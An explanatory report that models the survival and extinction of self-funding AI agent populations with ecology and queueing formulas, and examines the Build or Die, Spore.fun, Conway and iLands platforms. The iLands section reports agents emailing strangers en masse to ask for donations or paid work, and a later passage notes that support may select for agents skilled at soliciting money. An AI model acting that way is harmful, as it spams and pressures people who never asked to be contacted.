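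Trading bots provide the closest data on automated earners. Wu and Öz (2026), in *To Wait or To Probe*, studied bots that operate on the Base blockchain and profit from price differences between exchanges. Their model assumes free entry, with bots joining until expected profits are zero. On 7 July 2025, Base began processing transactions at much shorter intervals. The number of active bots fell from 983 in the four weeks before the week of the change to 462 in the four weeks after it.

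The number of bots that searched by sending repeated trial transactions fell from 782 to 157. Among those active afterwards, the average success rate dropped from 5.7% to 3.8%, and transaction fees per success rose by about 19%. Bots that planned their trades before sending them became more numerous and more successful. The new intervals put the first group at a disadvantage, so the figures can't show how those bots would have done if their competitors had left and nothing else had changed.

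Base later raised its minimum transaction fee several times, which drove out more of the bots that relied on repeated trials. After two of the increases, the survivors' trading volume per attempt rose, from $0.36 to $0.87 and from $0.46 to $1.31. After a third, it fell during a general decline in trading. The rises could mean that the survivors faced less competition, but they could equally mean, as Wu and Öz suggest, that the bots stopped making their least promising attempts. Profit per attempt may not have risen with volume, because each attempt had become more expensive.

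An influx of new bots in September 2025 looks more like movement around an equilibrium. Before the influx, 30 to 50 bots a week searched by repeated trials. The number reached 220 after two new tokens launched, then fell to about 35 by early October. Of the 504 such bots active during the four weeks, 464 appeared only in that period. Crowding may have returned the number to its earlier level, but trading in the new tokens also declined, which alone could have driven out most of the newcomers.

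*Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (2026) compares trading bots on the Ethereum blockchain at different levels of competition. Bots in what appeared to be a less contested group made about 30 times as much profit per transaction as bots in a group that relied on high volume. This is consistent with crowding, but the two groups make different kinds of trades, and the comparison does not measure how one bot's income changes when another leaves.

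No published measurement of this kind appears to exist for AI agents that pay their own costs, but a controlled experiment could provide one. Zhang and Shang, for example, ran groups of six agents that competed for three paid tasks a day. An experimenter could remove randomly chosen agents from some such groups and compare the remaining agents' income with income in untouched groups. With a fixed supply of tasks, the remaining agents would almost certainly earn more, so a realistic test would need customers who could also take their business elsewhere.

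A rise in survivors' income doesn't rule out a later collapse. In the example with the $16 bill, halving the population from 80 to 40 raises each survivor's surplus by 20 cents, but halving it again to 20 removes the gain. Both changes are small compared with daily swings of $20. With 40 agents, an observer would need about 1,000 days of accounts for 20 cents to equal two standard errors. The observer would learn more by finding out which bills the agents share and whether a smaller group could stop paying them.

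## Estimating how long a small equilibrium lasts

A crowded population that loses a few agents tends to grow back to its equilibrium size. A long enough run of bad luck can still reduce it to zero, and without outside launches it stays there. The persistence time is the expected time until the population reaches zero. The persistence times of two populations that both settle at 50 agents can differ by a factor of 700,000, because one recovers from losses much faster than the other.

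### Why a stable population still dies out

Suppose a market has room for at most 100 agents. However well they are doing, there is some chance that they all fail within the next year without making a copy. If that chance is never less than c, the probability that the population survives n years is at most (1 − c)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. So extinction is certain in the long run, but it may take millions of years if c is tiny.

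Until it dies out, the population has a fairly predictable spread of sizes, called its quasi-stationary distribution. *Approximating time to extinction for endemic infection models* (Clancy and Tjia, 2017) defines this as the chance of each size after a long time, given that the population still exists. The distribution does not depend on the starting size.

The quasi-stationary distribution also gives the persistence time. A population whose agents die one at a time can reach zero only from a size of one. If q₁ is the chance that a surviving population is down to one agent, and μ is the death rate per agent, extinction happens at the rate μq₁ and the persistence time is 1/(μq₁).

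The extinction rate does not rise with age. A settled population that has lasted 50 years is as likely to die out in the next ten as it was in the first ten, unless its present size is known to be unusually low. In *Extinction times in the subcritical stochastic SIS logistic epidemic*, Brightwell, House and Luczak (2013) describe a population that typically spends most of its time near the equilibrium and makes occasional excursions away from it, until one reaches zero.

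### Two populations of 50 agents

The stochastic logistic model is the standard way to calculate a persistence time. Epidemiologists use it for infections that people can catch repeatedly. Nåsell (2022) notes in *Approximations of the Quasi-Stationary Distribution of a Logistic SIS Model for Endemic Infections* that others have applied it to rumours, a chemical reaction and populations with limited growth.

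For agents, imagine a market with K places, each of which can support one agent. Each agent dies at the rate μ and tries to make copies at the rate Rμ, but a copy survives only if it lands on an empty place. With n agents, the population therefore has

births at the rate Rμn(1 − n/K)

deaths at the rate μn

R is the ratio of births to deaths when there is no crowding. Births and deaths balance at K(1 − 1/R) agents, which is the equilibrium size. (In the simpler logistic equation used earlier, K was the equilibrium size itself.)

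To die out, the population has to fall through every size below the equilibrium, and at each of those sizes births are more likely than deaths. The ratio of births to deaths at size n is R(1 − n/K). The persistence time grows roughly as the product of these ratios over all sizes from one up to the equilibrium. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the sum is close to

K(ln R − 1 + 1/R)

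The persistence time therefore grows roughly as e raised to this power. Andersson and Djehiche published the full approximation in 1998, and Clancy and Tjia give it as

T ≈ (1/μ) × √(2π/K) × R/(R − 1)² × e^(K(ln R − 1 + 1/R))

Since 1/μ is an agent's average lifespan, the rest of the formula is a number of lifetimes. In *Extinction times for birth-death processes*, Doering, Sargsyan and Sander reached the same result by a different argument and showed that its relative error shrinks in proportion to 1/K.

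Here are two populations with the same equilibrium size:

| | Strong recovery | Weak recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Births per death without crowding, R | 2 | 1.1 |
| Places, K | 100 | 550 |
| Equilibrium size | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation of size | about 7 | about 22 |
| Time to make up half of a small loss | 0.7 lifetimes | 7 lifetimes |
| Exponent in the formula | 19.3 | 2.4 |
| Persistence time by the formula | 123 million lifetimes | 132 lifetimes |
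| Exact persistence time from 50 agents | 128 million lifetimes | 181 lifetimes |

The last row comes from an exact sum that Clancy and Tjia also give. Both markets have about 50 agents, so a single count would not show which population is at greater risk. When the weakly recovering population falls to 30, births exceed deaths by only 4%, compared with 40% in the other population at the same size, so it drifts back slowly and further bad luck can easily take it lower.

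An observer needs the agents' average lifespan to convert lifetimes into years. In the crowded population of 100 invented agents, about 98 died each year, so the average lifespan was about a year. At that lifespan, the two populations would last 128 million years and 181 years on average. If agents lasted only 30 days, the populations would last about 10 million years and 15 years.

The weakly recovering population lasts 181 years on average, but it could still die out soon. Once it has settled into its quasi-stationary distribution, it has about a 6% chance of dying out in any ten lifetimes.

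A population that starts small may never reach its equilibrium. Doering and colleagues show that starting with n agents multiplies the average persistence time by about 1 − R^(−n), because the population has about an R^(−n) chance of dying out early, the same risk that a lineage faces. With R at 1.1, starting from a single founder reduces the average persistence time to about 9% of its full value, although the few populations that become established last as long as any other established population.

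### Where the approximations fail

The formula greatly overestimates persistence time when R is very close to 1, because it divides by (R − 1)². Suppose a market has 550 places and R is 1.01, so the equilibrium is about five agents. The formula gives a persistence time of about 1,100 lifetimes, while the exact sum, starting from five agents, gives about 14.

Brightwell and colleagues explain that the population's behaviour changes within a "critical window", where R differs from 1 by an amount of order 1/√K. With 550 places, 1/√K is about 0.04. An R of 1.1 is a little more than twice that far from 1, which is why the formula's estimate in the table was already about a quarter too low. A computer can easily calculate the exact sum, so there is little reason to use the formula in such cases.

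Another shortcut is much more dangerous. It fits a bell curve to records of the population's size and uses the curve to estimate how often the size would reach zero. For the strongly recovering population, this gives a persistence time of about 1.3 trillion lifetimes, 10,000 times the true value. Clancy and Tjia tested this approximation because researchers use it widely, and they found it extremely poor. A bell curve can describe ordinary fluctuations well and still give a poor estimate of how often a fluctuation is large enough to cause extinction.

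### Persistence times for the invented agents

The invented agent has a 5% margin when customers are plentiful. With account loss at 0.1% a day, a lineage with one founder has an 80% chance of dying out. In the logistic model without crowding, that chance is 1/R, so R is about 1.25. The agents' growth rate of 0.057% a day then implies a lifespan of about 440 days (1.2 years). The logistic model doesn't track each agent's reserve, but with these two values it roughly matches the agents' growth and the random variation in their numbers.

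If crowding held these agents at an equilibrium of 50, the population would last about 1,270 agent lifetimes, or 1,500 years. Thin margins alone therefore do not quickly drive a population of this size to extinction, provided that the agents' luck is independent and their margins improve when their numbers fall.

Outside competitors can take away most of that improvement. The earlier population that settled at about 30 agents competed with 4,900 outside sellers and lost accounts at 0.2% a day. Even if nearly all its members died, the survivors' margin would rise only from 6.5% to 7.1%. R is then about 1.07, and the population would last roughly 70 lifetimes, or 65 years. At the other extreme, a population that had a fixed customer budget to itself would almost never die out by chance.

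These figures assume that prices, customers and the agents' abilities stay the same, which is unlikely for even five years. They are therefore not long-range forecasts. A persistence time of 1,500 years is better read as an extinction risk of about 0.07% a year under present conditions. If conditions change so that agents can no longer replace their losses, the equilibrium disappears and the calculation no longer applies.

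### How shared losses weaken the protection of numbers

The calculation so far treats each agent's death as independent of the others. *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes* (Lande, 1993) compares this kind of chance with two kinds that affect a whole population: continual fluctuations in conditions, and sudden catastrophes that remove a fixed share of its members. In Lande's models, populations grow at a constant average rate r until they reach a ceiling K.

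When only individual chance matters and r is positive, the persistence time grows almost exponentially with the ceiling, in proportion to e^(aK)/K. Here a is 2r/V₁, and V₁ measures how much luck varies between individuals. Under shared fluctuations, the persistence time grows only as a power of the ceiling:

T ∝ K^c, where c = 2r/v − 1

Here v is the variance of the shared shocks to growth. Under catastrophes, persistence time also grows as a power of K, with a smaller exponent when catastrophes are more frequent relative to growth. If long-run growth is negative, persistence time grows only with the logarithm of K, whatever the source of randomness.

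The table applies Lande's formulas to the invented agents, which grow by about 21% a year when uncrowded. Each row includes only one kind of bad luck.

| Source of bad luck | Ceiling of 50 | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual chance | 24,000 years | 700 million years | over 10^18 years |
| Shared fluctuations in growth, standard deviation 46 percentage points a year | 430 years | 900 years | 1,850 years |
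| Half the agents lost every 5 years on average | 930 years | 2,100 years | 4,600 years |
| Half the agents lost every 2 years on average | 26 years | 31 years | 36 years |

If chance affects each agent independently, doubling the population ceiling from 50 to 100 makes the population last about 30,000 times as long. If fluctuations affect all agents together, or the population is halved every five years, doubling the ceiling only roughly doubles the persistence time. If the population is halved every two years, long-run growth is negative and each doubling of the ceiling adds only five years.

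The first row gives 24,000 years for 50 agents, compared with 1,500 in the logistic model, because Lande's populations grow at full speed until they reach the ceiling. In the logistic model, crowding slows growth gradually as the population rises, which weakens its recovery from losses. A real population would also face several kinds of bad luck at once, so it would tend to die out sooner than any single row indicates.

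If r is greater than v, the persistence time rises more than in proportion to the ceiling, and even a population of modest size can last a long time. Lande was mainly disputing the claim that shared shocks make almost any population short-lived. Daniel Goodman had argued in 1987 that, in a fluctuating environment, the persistence time always rises less than in proportion to the ceiling. Lande traced this result to an assumption that amounted to negative long-run growth, and remarked that few species would exist today if that assumption were generally true.

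When agents have thin margins, r is small, so even a little shared variation can exceed it. Nobody has measured v for a population of self-funding agents, so an observer can't tell which row of the table best describes one, and a large population is weak evidence of safety.

### Minimum viable populations in ecology

Conservationists often choose a time span and ask how large a population must be to have a good chance of lasting that long. In 1981 the ecologist Mark Shaffer defined a minimum viable population as the smallest isolated population with a 99% chance of surviving for 1,000 years, allowing for chance births and deaths, changes in the environment, genetic problems and natural catastrophes. Flather, Hayward and colleagues (2011) write in *Minimum viable populations* that Shaffer chose both figures tentatively and arbitrarily. Later researchers more often used a 95% chance over 50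 to 100 years.

In *Minimum viable population size*, Traill, Bradshaw and Brook (2007) made the best-known attempt to find a typical value. They collected published estimates for 212 species and adjusted them all to a 99% chance of surviving for 40 generations. The median was 4,169 individuals, with a 95% confidence interval of 3,577 to 5,129. They found no reliable way to predict a species' minimum from traits such as body weight or fertility, and concluded that each population's minimum depends on its circumstances.

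A later review by Traill and others went further, arguing that populations need at least 5,000 adults. Flather and colleagues replied that neither data nor theory supports a universal minimum. Nine estimates for the grizzly bear, all adjusted to the same standard, ranged from 395 to 44,259. Among 52 species with more than one estimate, the largest estimate was typically about 15 times the smallest. Estimates that vary this much within one species are a poor guide to any particular population, let alone to a different species.

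They also objected that some of the data came from populations already in steep decline. In a related set of 1,198 populations, the median minimum was 1,181, but it dropped to 355 when they kept only the roughly stable ones. If a population is in steep decline, a larger starting number only delays extinction unless somebody finds and removes the cause. The passenger pigeon, for example, once numbered between three and five billion and still died out.

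Flather and colleagues objected to using one number instead of studying the population concerned. They still suspected that many species would need thousands of individuals, spread over several populations, to last in the long term.

### Why animal figures do not carry over to agents

Part of the 4,169 median reflects inbreeding. In a small animal population, relatives mate and their young tend to be less healthy. Traill and colleagues' adjustment multiplies an estimate by about 3.4 if the original study left inbreeding out. Dividing the median by that factor would lower it to about 1,200. Self-funding agents have no equivalent problem, because they do not mate and an exact copy of a program is as capable as the original.

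The same adjustment also multiplies the animal estimates by about 1.5 to account for catastrophes. That factor is based on events such as droughts and epidemics, so it can't be used to estimate how often a payment company closes accounts or a shared software fault stops every copy.

Forty generations is also a hard period to apply to agents, because it would be nearly 50 years for the invented agent but just over three years for agents that lasted 30 days. Even with the genetics removed and the period converted, the animals' growth rates would still be wrong for agents, and persistence time depends heavily on growth.

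### A minimum for the invented agents

A minimum for agents therefore has to come from their own births, deaths and shared risks. Take a 95% chance of surviving for 20 years as the standard. Suppose that the invented agents have already settled around their equilibrium, that R is 1.25 and the average lifespan 1.2 years, and that nothing ever affects many agents at once. The logistic model then gives:

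| Equilibrium size | Persistence time | Chance of surviving 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 73 years | 76% |
| 30 | 200 years | 90% |
| 37 | 405 years | 95% |
| 40 | 550 years | 96% |
| 50 | 1,500 years | 99% |

The minimum viable population is 37 agents at equilibrium, so launching 37 agents in a market that can support only 20 would not make the population safe. A single founder would not be safe in a market with room for 37 either, because its lineage would probably die out early.

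Stricter standards do not raise the minimum much, because persistence time grows quickly with population size. A 99% chance of lasting 20 years requires 53 agents, and Shaffer's standard of 99% over 1,000 years requires about 90. The strength of recovery makes a larger difference. With the same lifespan and the original 95% standard, the minimum would be about 15 agents if R were 2 and about 67 if R were 1.1. If R were 1 or less, there would be no equilibrium and so no minimum.

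An observer is unlikely to know R accurately. The invented agent's R is 1.25 at a 5% margin but would fall to 1 at a margin of about 3%. An observer with only one agent's accounts would need more than a human lifetime to distinguish those margins, so 37 illustrates the method and should not be treated as another magic number.

The assumption that agents fail independently is even more important. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a single event, such as a theft from a shared wallet or a fault in shared code, kills every agent. The chance of avoiding such an event for 20 years is 0.99^20, or 82%, so no population size can meet the 95% standard. Meeting it requires an annual chance below about 0.26%, or one in 390.

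## Recognising a population that people keep going

A population can also hold steady while its agents lose money if people keep launching new agents or refilling the wallets of old ones. OpenLife's six agents, for example, kept running on an allowance from the researchers. Counting the running agents would not distinguish such a population from one at a natural equilibrium.

### A steady 120 agents with no profit

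If people launch agents at a constant rate and the agents make no copies, then

average number alive = launches per day × average lifespan in days

This is Little's law, from queueing theory. Each launch adds one lifespan to the total days that agents spend running, and dividing that total by the length of the period gives the average number of agents alive.

Suppose people launch two agents a day with $300 each, and each agent loses $5 a day. An agent then lasts 60 days, so 120 are alive on average. These people put in $600 a day, which is the same amount that 120 agents lose in a day.

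If half the agents died at once, new launches would bring the number back to 120 within 60 days, but without launches all 120 would disappear in that time. Populations that started with 5, 30 or 100 agents would also move towards 120 as people launched more. In the fleet experiment proposed earlier, that convergence is the sign of an equilibrium, so the experiment works only if nobody launches agents while it runs.

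### When supported agents also make copies

Let C be the average number of copies an agent makes during its life. If C is below 1, each launch leads to 1 + C + C² + … agents in all, which adds up to 1/(1 − C). So

average number alive = launches per day × average lifespan / (1 − C)

With two launches a day and 60-day lifespans, the population is 240 if C is 0.5 and 1,200 if C is 0.9.

The invented agent, with its 5% margin and account loss at 0.2% a day, lasts about 295 days and makes 0.87 copies on average. One outside launch every ten days would keep about 220 of these agents running. Existing agents would pay for 87% of new agents, and the average agent would make a profit. Without the launches, the population would still die out, because it would lose money through account loss faster than it earned more.

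### Sources, sinks and rescue

H. Ronald Pulliam's *Sources, Sinks, and Population Regulation* (1988) describes this situation in ecology. A source habitat, where more animals are born than die, produces a surplus that can maintain the population of a sink habitat, where births don't keep up with deaths. *Impact of a classic paper by H. Ronald Pulliam* (Hull, Morzillo and Liu, 2011) describes sink populations' dependence on these arrivals as part of Pulliam's central message. For supported agents, somebody's money usually takes the place of the source habitat.

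However, a population with more deaths than births is not always a true sink. It may be a pseudo-sink, where deaths exceed births only because newcomers push the population above the size the habitat can support. If the newcomers stopped coming, the population would shrink but survive.

The crowded market described earlier can become a pseudo-sink. Its customers spend $1,050 a day, and with account loss at 0.1% it supports about 102 agents. If people launched three more agents every five days, each with $300, the number would rise to about 120. Each agent would then take in $8.75 a day and run a net loss of $1.25, and only about one in eight new agents would be a copy.

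| Population | Outside launches | Number alive | Average daily surplus | Share of births that agents pay for | If launches stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprofitable agents | 2 a day | 120 | −$5.00 | 0% | Gone in 60 days |
| Profitable agents, frequent account loss | 1 every 10 days | 220 | $0.50 | 87% | Halves about every 4.5 years |
| Crowded market | 3 every 5 days | 120 | −$1.25 | 13% | Settles at about 102 |

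Without support, the profitable agents die out, while the agents in the crowded market survive even though they had been losing money. Neither current profits nor the share of copies is enough to tell whether a population needs its backers.

Newcomers can also save a viable population from dying out through bad luck. Ecologists call this the rescue effect. A population of the invented agents with an equilibrium of 20 would last 73 years on average. With one outside launch a year, it would take more than 500 years on average to first reach zero, because a newcomer would often arrive when only a few agents were left. Even after it reached zero, a later launch could restart it. People who restore agents after a shock, as in Lo and Zhao's model, have a similar effect.

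### The living and the dead on Build or Die

Build or Die was a service that gave each AI agent a server, a wallet and a public web address. The agent's owner paid a deposit, and the service deducted the cost of each "cycle", in which the agent woke, planned and acted. Its list of dead agents, *The Graveyard*, has 66 entries. Of the first 20 agents listed, six ran out of money, five were killed by their owners, and nine have no stated cause of death. Those nine all died by 23 March 2026 and the other 11 after 20 April, so the service probably began recording causes between those dates.

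These 20 agents ran for 5 to 950 cycles. The six that ran out of money all lasted at least 152 cycles, while four of the five that owners killed had run for fewer than 40. Lifespans on such a service therefore depend partly on the owners' patience. The agent that ran for 950 cycles never had a caller, according to its epitaph.

This list alone is not enough to calculate a death rate, because it excludes the agents still running. Its cycles can't be read as days, because agents chose how often to wake. It would also omit agents rescued by their owners, who had 24 hours to pay more after an agent's deposit reached zero, according to Build or Die's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (2026).

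Two counts from different times are more informative. In an early post on Product Hunt's *build or die* page, the founder reported 23 agents launched and 13 dead, leaving ten running. Build or Die's *Live Bots* later showed 14 running. If that count and the list of 66 dead date from about the same time, 53 more agents had died while the number running rose by four, so people must have launched about 57 in between. These are the operator's own figures, and the count of 14 covers only public agents.

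The operator also claims that many agents earn money and that those covering their costs live indefinitely. Its figures from April 2026 suggest that the earnings were tiny. The eight public agents that spent the most had used $51.73 in 37 days, or about 17 cents per agent per day. Each had listed deposits of $15 or slightly more. For three of them, the excess over $15 is within one cent of what their paid services would have earned at one cent a call. If all the excess was income, the eight agents earned $1.02 in total, about 2% of their costs.

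The later page gives a similar result. It shows 324 calls to the agents' services, worth $3.24 at a cent each, and 10,906 cycles, which would cost about $173 at April's average cost per cycle. At least some of the callers were other agents on the service, so their payments only moved money within the population. Several agents were still advertising for a first outside customer.

At 17 cents a day each, 120 agents would have cost about $21 a day to run, so one enthusiast could have supported them for years.

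Build or Die's *Autonomous AI Agents with Real Budgets* now lists "Season One" as offline. Agents that ran on the operator's servers presumably stopped when Season One closed, however much money they had in their wallets. The closure removed the agents' computers as well as their backers, so it does not test what happens when launches stop.

### Counts from other services

A population's death rate can depend heavily on what counts as "dead". *Platform Autopsy*, by chunxiaoxx, reports that on 17 May 2026 another agent platform had 334 registered agents, of which eight were dead and 319 had "retired". The death rate is about 2% without the retired agents and 98% with them. The post blames the platform's economic design, in which agents received a one-time gift of tokens at registration and most used it up without finding a steady income.

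On Spore.fun, agents made copies under their own rules. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) traced the original agent's descendants and counted two in the next generation, then six, four and one. By 18 May 2025 all 13 were dead, and only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet. Spore.fun would look self-sustaining for several generations if judged only by who started the new agents, but the money came from traders who bought the agents' tokens, not from customers. Automated traders also bought up new tokens the moment they went on sale, leaving little for anyone else, which wiped out one early generation.

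The published figures for Conway count agents started or registered, not agents that survived. The founder, Sigil Wen, claimed in February 2026 that thousands were already running, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). An account of Conway Research's launch put registrations at more than 18,000 within a few days. A person can register an agent and never fund it, so registrations don't show whether agents make a profit. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* noted that nobody had yet verified whether Conway's computing market worked at a meaningful scale.

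### Testing for outside support on iLands

To distinguish self-funding from outside support, an observer should trace the source of each agent's first money and any later top-ups. Payments between agents don't count as income for the population. The observer should then count how many new agents were paid for by existing ones, and work out what would happen if people stopped launching agents and topping them up. A planned pause in both would be the best evidence, but it has to outlast the agents' reserves. In the population of 120 unprofitable agents, 92 would still be running on their reserves after a two-week pause.

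iLands, which the company PawLogic opened to the public in late July 2026, is the largest case with published numbers. People create agents through a phone app, and the agents sell services to people and to each other. These are the agents that sent Tangermann the emails asking for $20. The ethicist Jeff Sebo received about 40 emails from them in a week, most of which asked for donations or paid work, according to Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*. The founder, Kaixin Tang, replied that a review had found no person or platform instruction behind the emails.

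According to Tang's own figures, which Smith (2026) reposted on 10 September, more than 27,000 agents were running. Each started with the equivalent of $3 to $10 and used about 23 cents of computing a day, and PawLogic was covering much of the cost. So the first money came from the company, and the agents were launched from outside the population.

If agents started with $6.50 on average and earned nothing from outside, they would last about 28 days. Keeping 27,000 of them running would take about 960 launches a day, and the starting balances would cost roughly $6,200 a day, or $2.3 million a year. If the launches and top-ups stopped, nearly all the agents would run out of money within six weeks.

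Tang also reported that only 173 agents had reached a zero balance. This is weak evidence of a low failure rate, because an agent with $10 and no income could run for 43 days, and the app had been public for only about 45 days when Smith reposted the figures. An agent with $3 would have run out in 13 days, so either most agents were very new or better funded, or somebody was adding money. An agent that reaches zero goes dormant rather than dying, and it can start again. PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026) describes one group of agents that pooled their money to rescue others.

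The agents would need few customers to support themselves. At 23 cents a day, one $20 sale every 87 days would cover an agent's costs, and the whole population would need about 310 such sales a day. Agents quoted prices in this range. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes more than a dozen offers of research in three days, at around $25 each.

One agent told Tangermann that its service had received no orders in 26 days. This is weak evidence that it could not break even. An agent making sales at random at the break-even rate would have a 74% chance of making none in 26 days. The chance that every agent in a group would make no sales falls to 5% with about ten such agents. The ten would also have to be chosen at random, not drawn from agents that write to strangers, because agents short of money have the most reason to do so.

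iLands was therefore a supported population when Tang gave these figures. How many of its agents could survive without PawLogic depends on their sales to outside customers, and Tang's figures don't include these.

### What outside support makes possible

Outside support pays for more attempts to find a profitable line of work. Suppose each launch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a lineage that supports itself. At two launches a day, finding one would take 500 days on average and cost $300,000 in starting reserves. Once an agent found profitable work, it could pay for copies of itself, and people could launch other agents to do the same work.

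Past failures do little to rule this out. Even if the 66 dead agents on Build or Die had been independent attempts, their failure would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 4% per launch. They were not independent, because many of the service's agents sold similar cryptocurrency data. Later agents will also run on better models. PawLogic plans to train its agents' models on records of their work, so even unprofitable agents could help later ones earn more.

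But support can also reward the wrong skills. An agent that lives on donations needs to be good at asking for them, and one on Spore.fun needs to be good at exciting traders. Thousands of launches on such services might produce agents that are better at raising money but still can't run a profitable business.

Dependence on backers matters more than the chance of later success when judging a population's current state, because the population would shrink or disappear if the backers left. The number of different kinds of work its agents try is a better guide to what the population could become than the number of agents. A population could also stop needing its backers without visibly changing in size. The 

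accounts would show this first, as outside customers paid a growing share of the agents' costs, starting from the 2% or less that Build or Die's agents seem to have earned.
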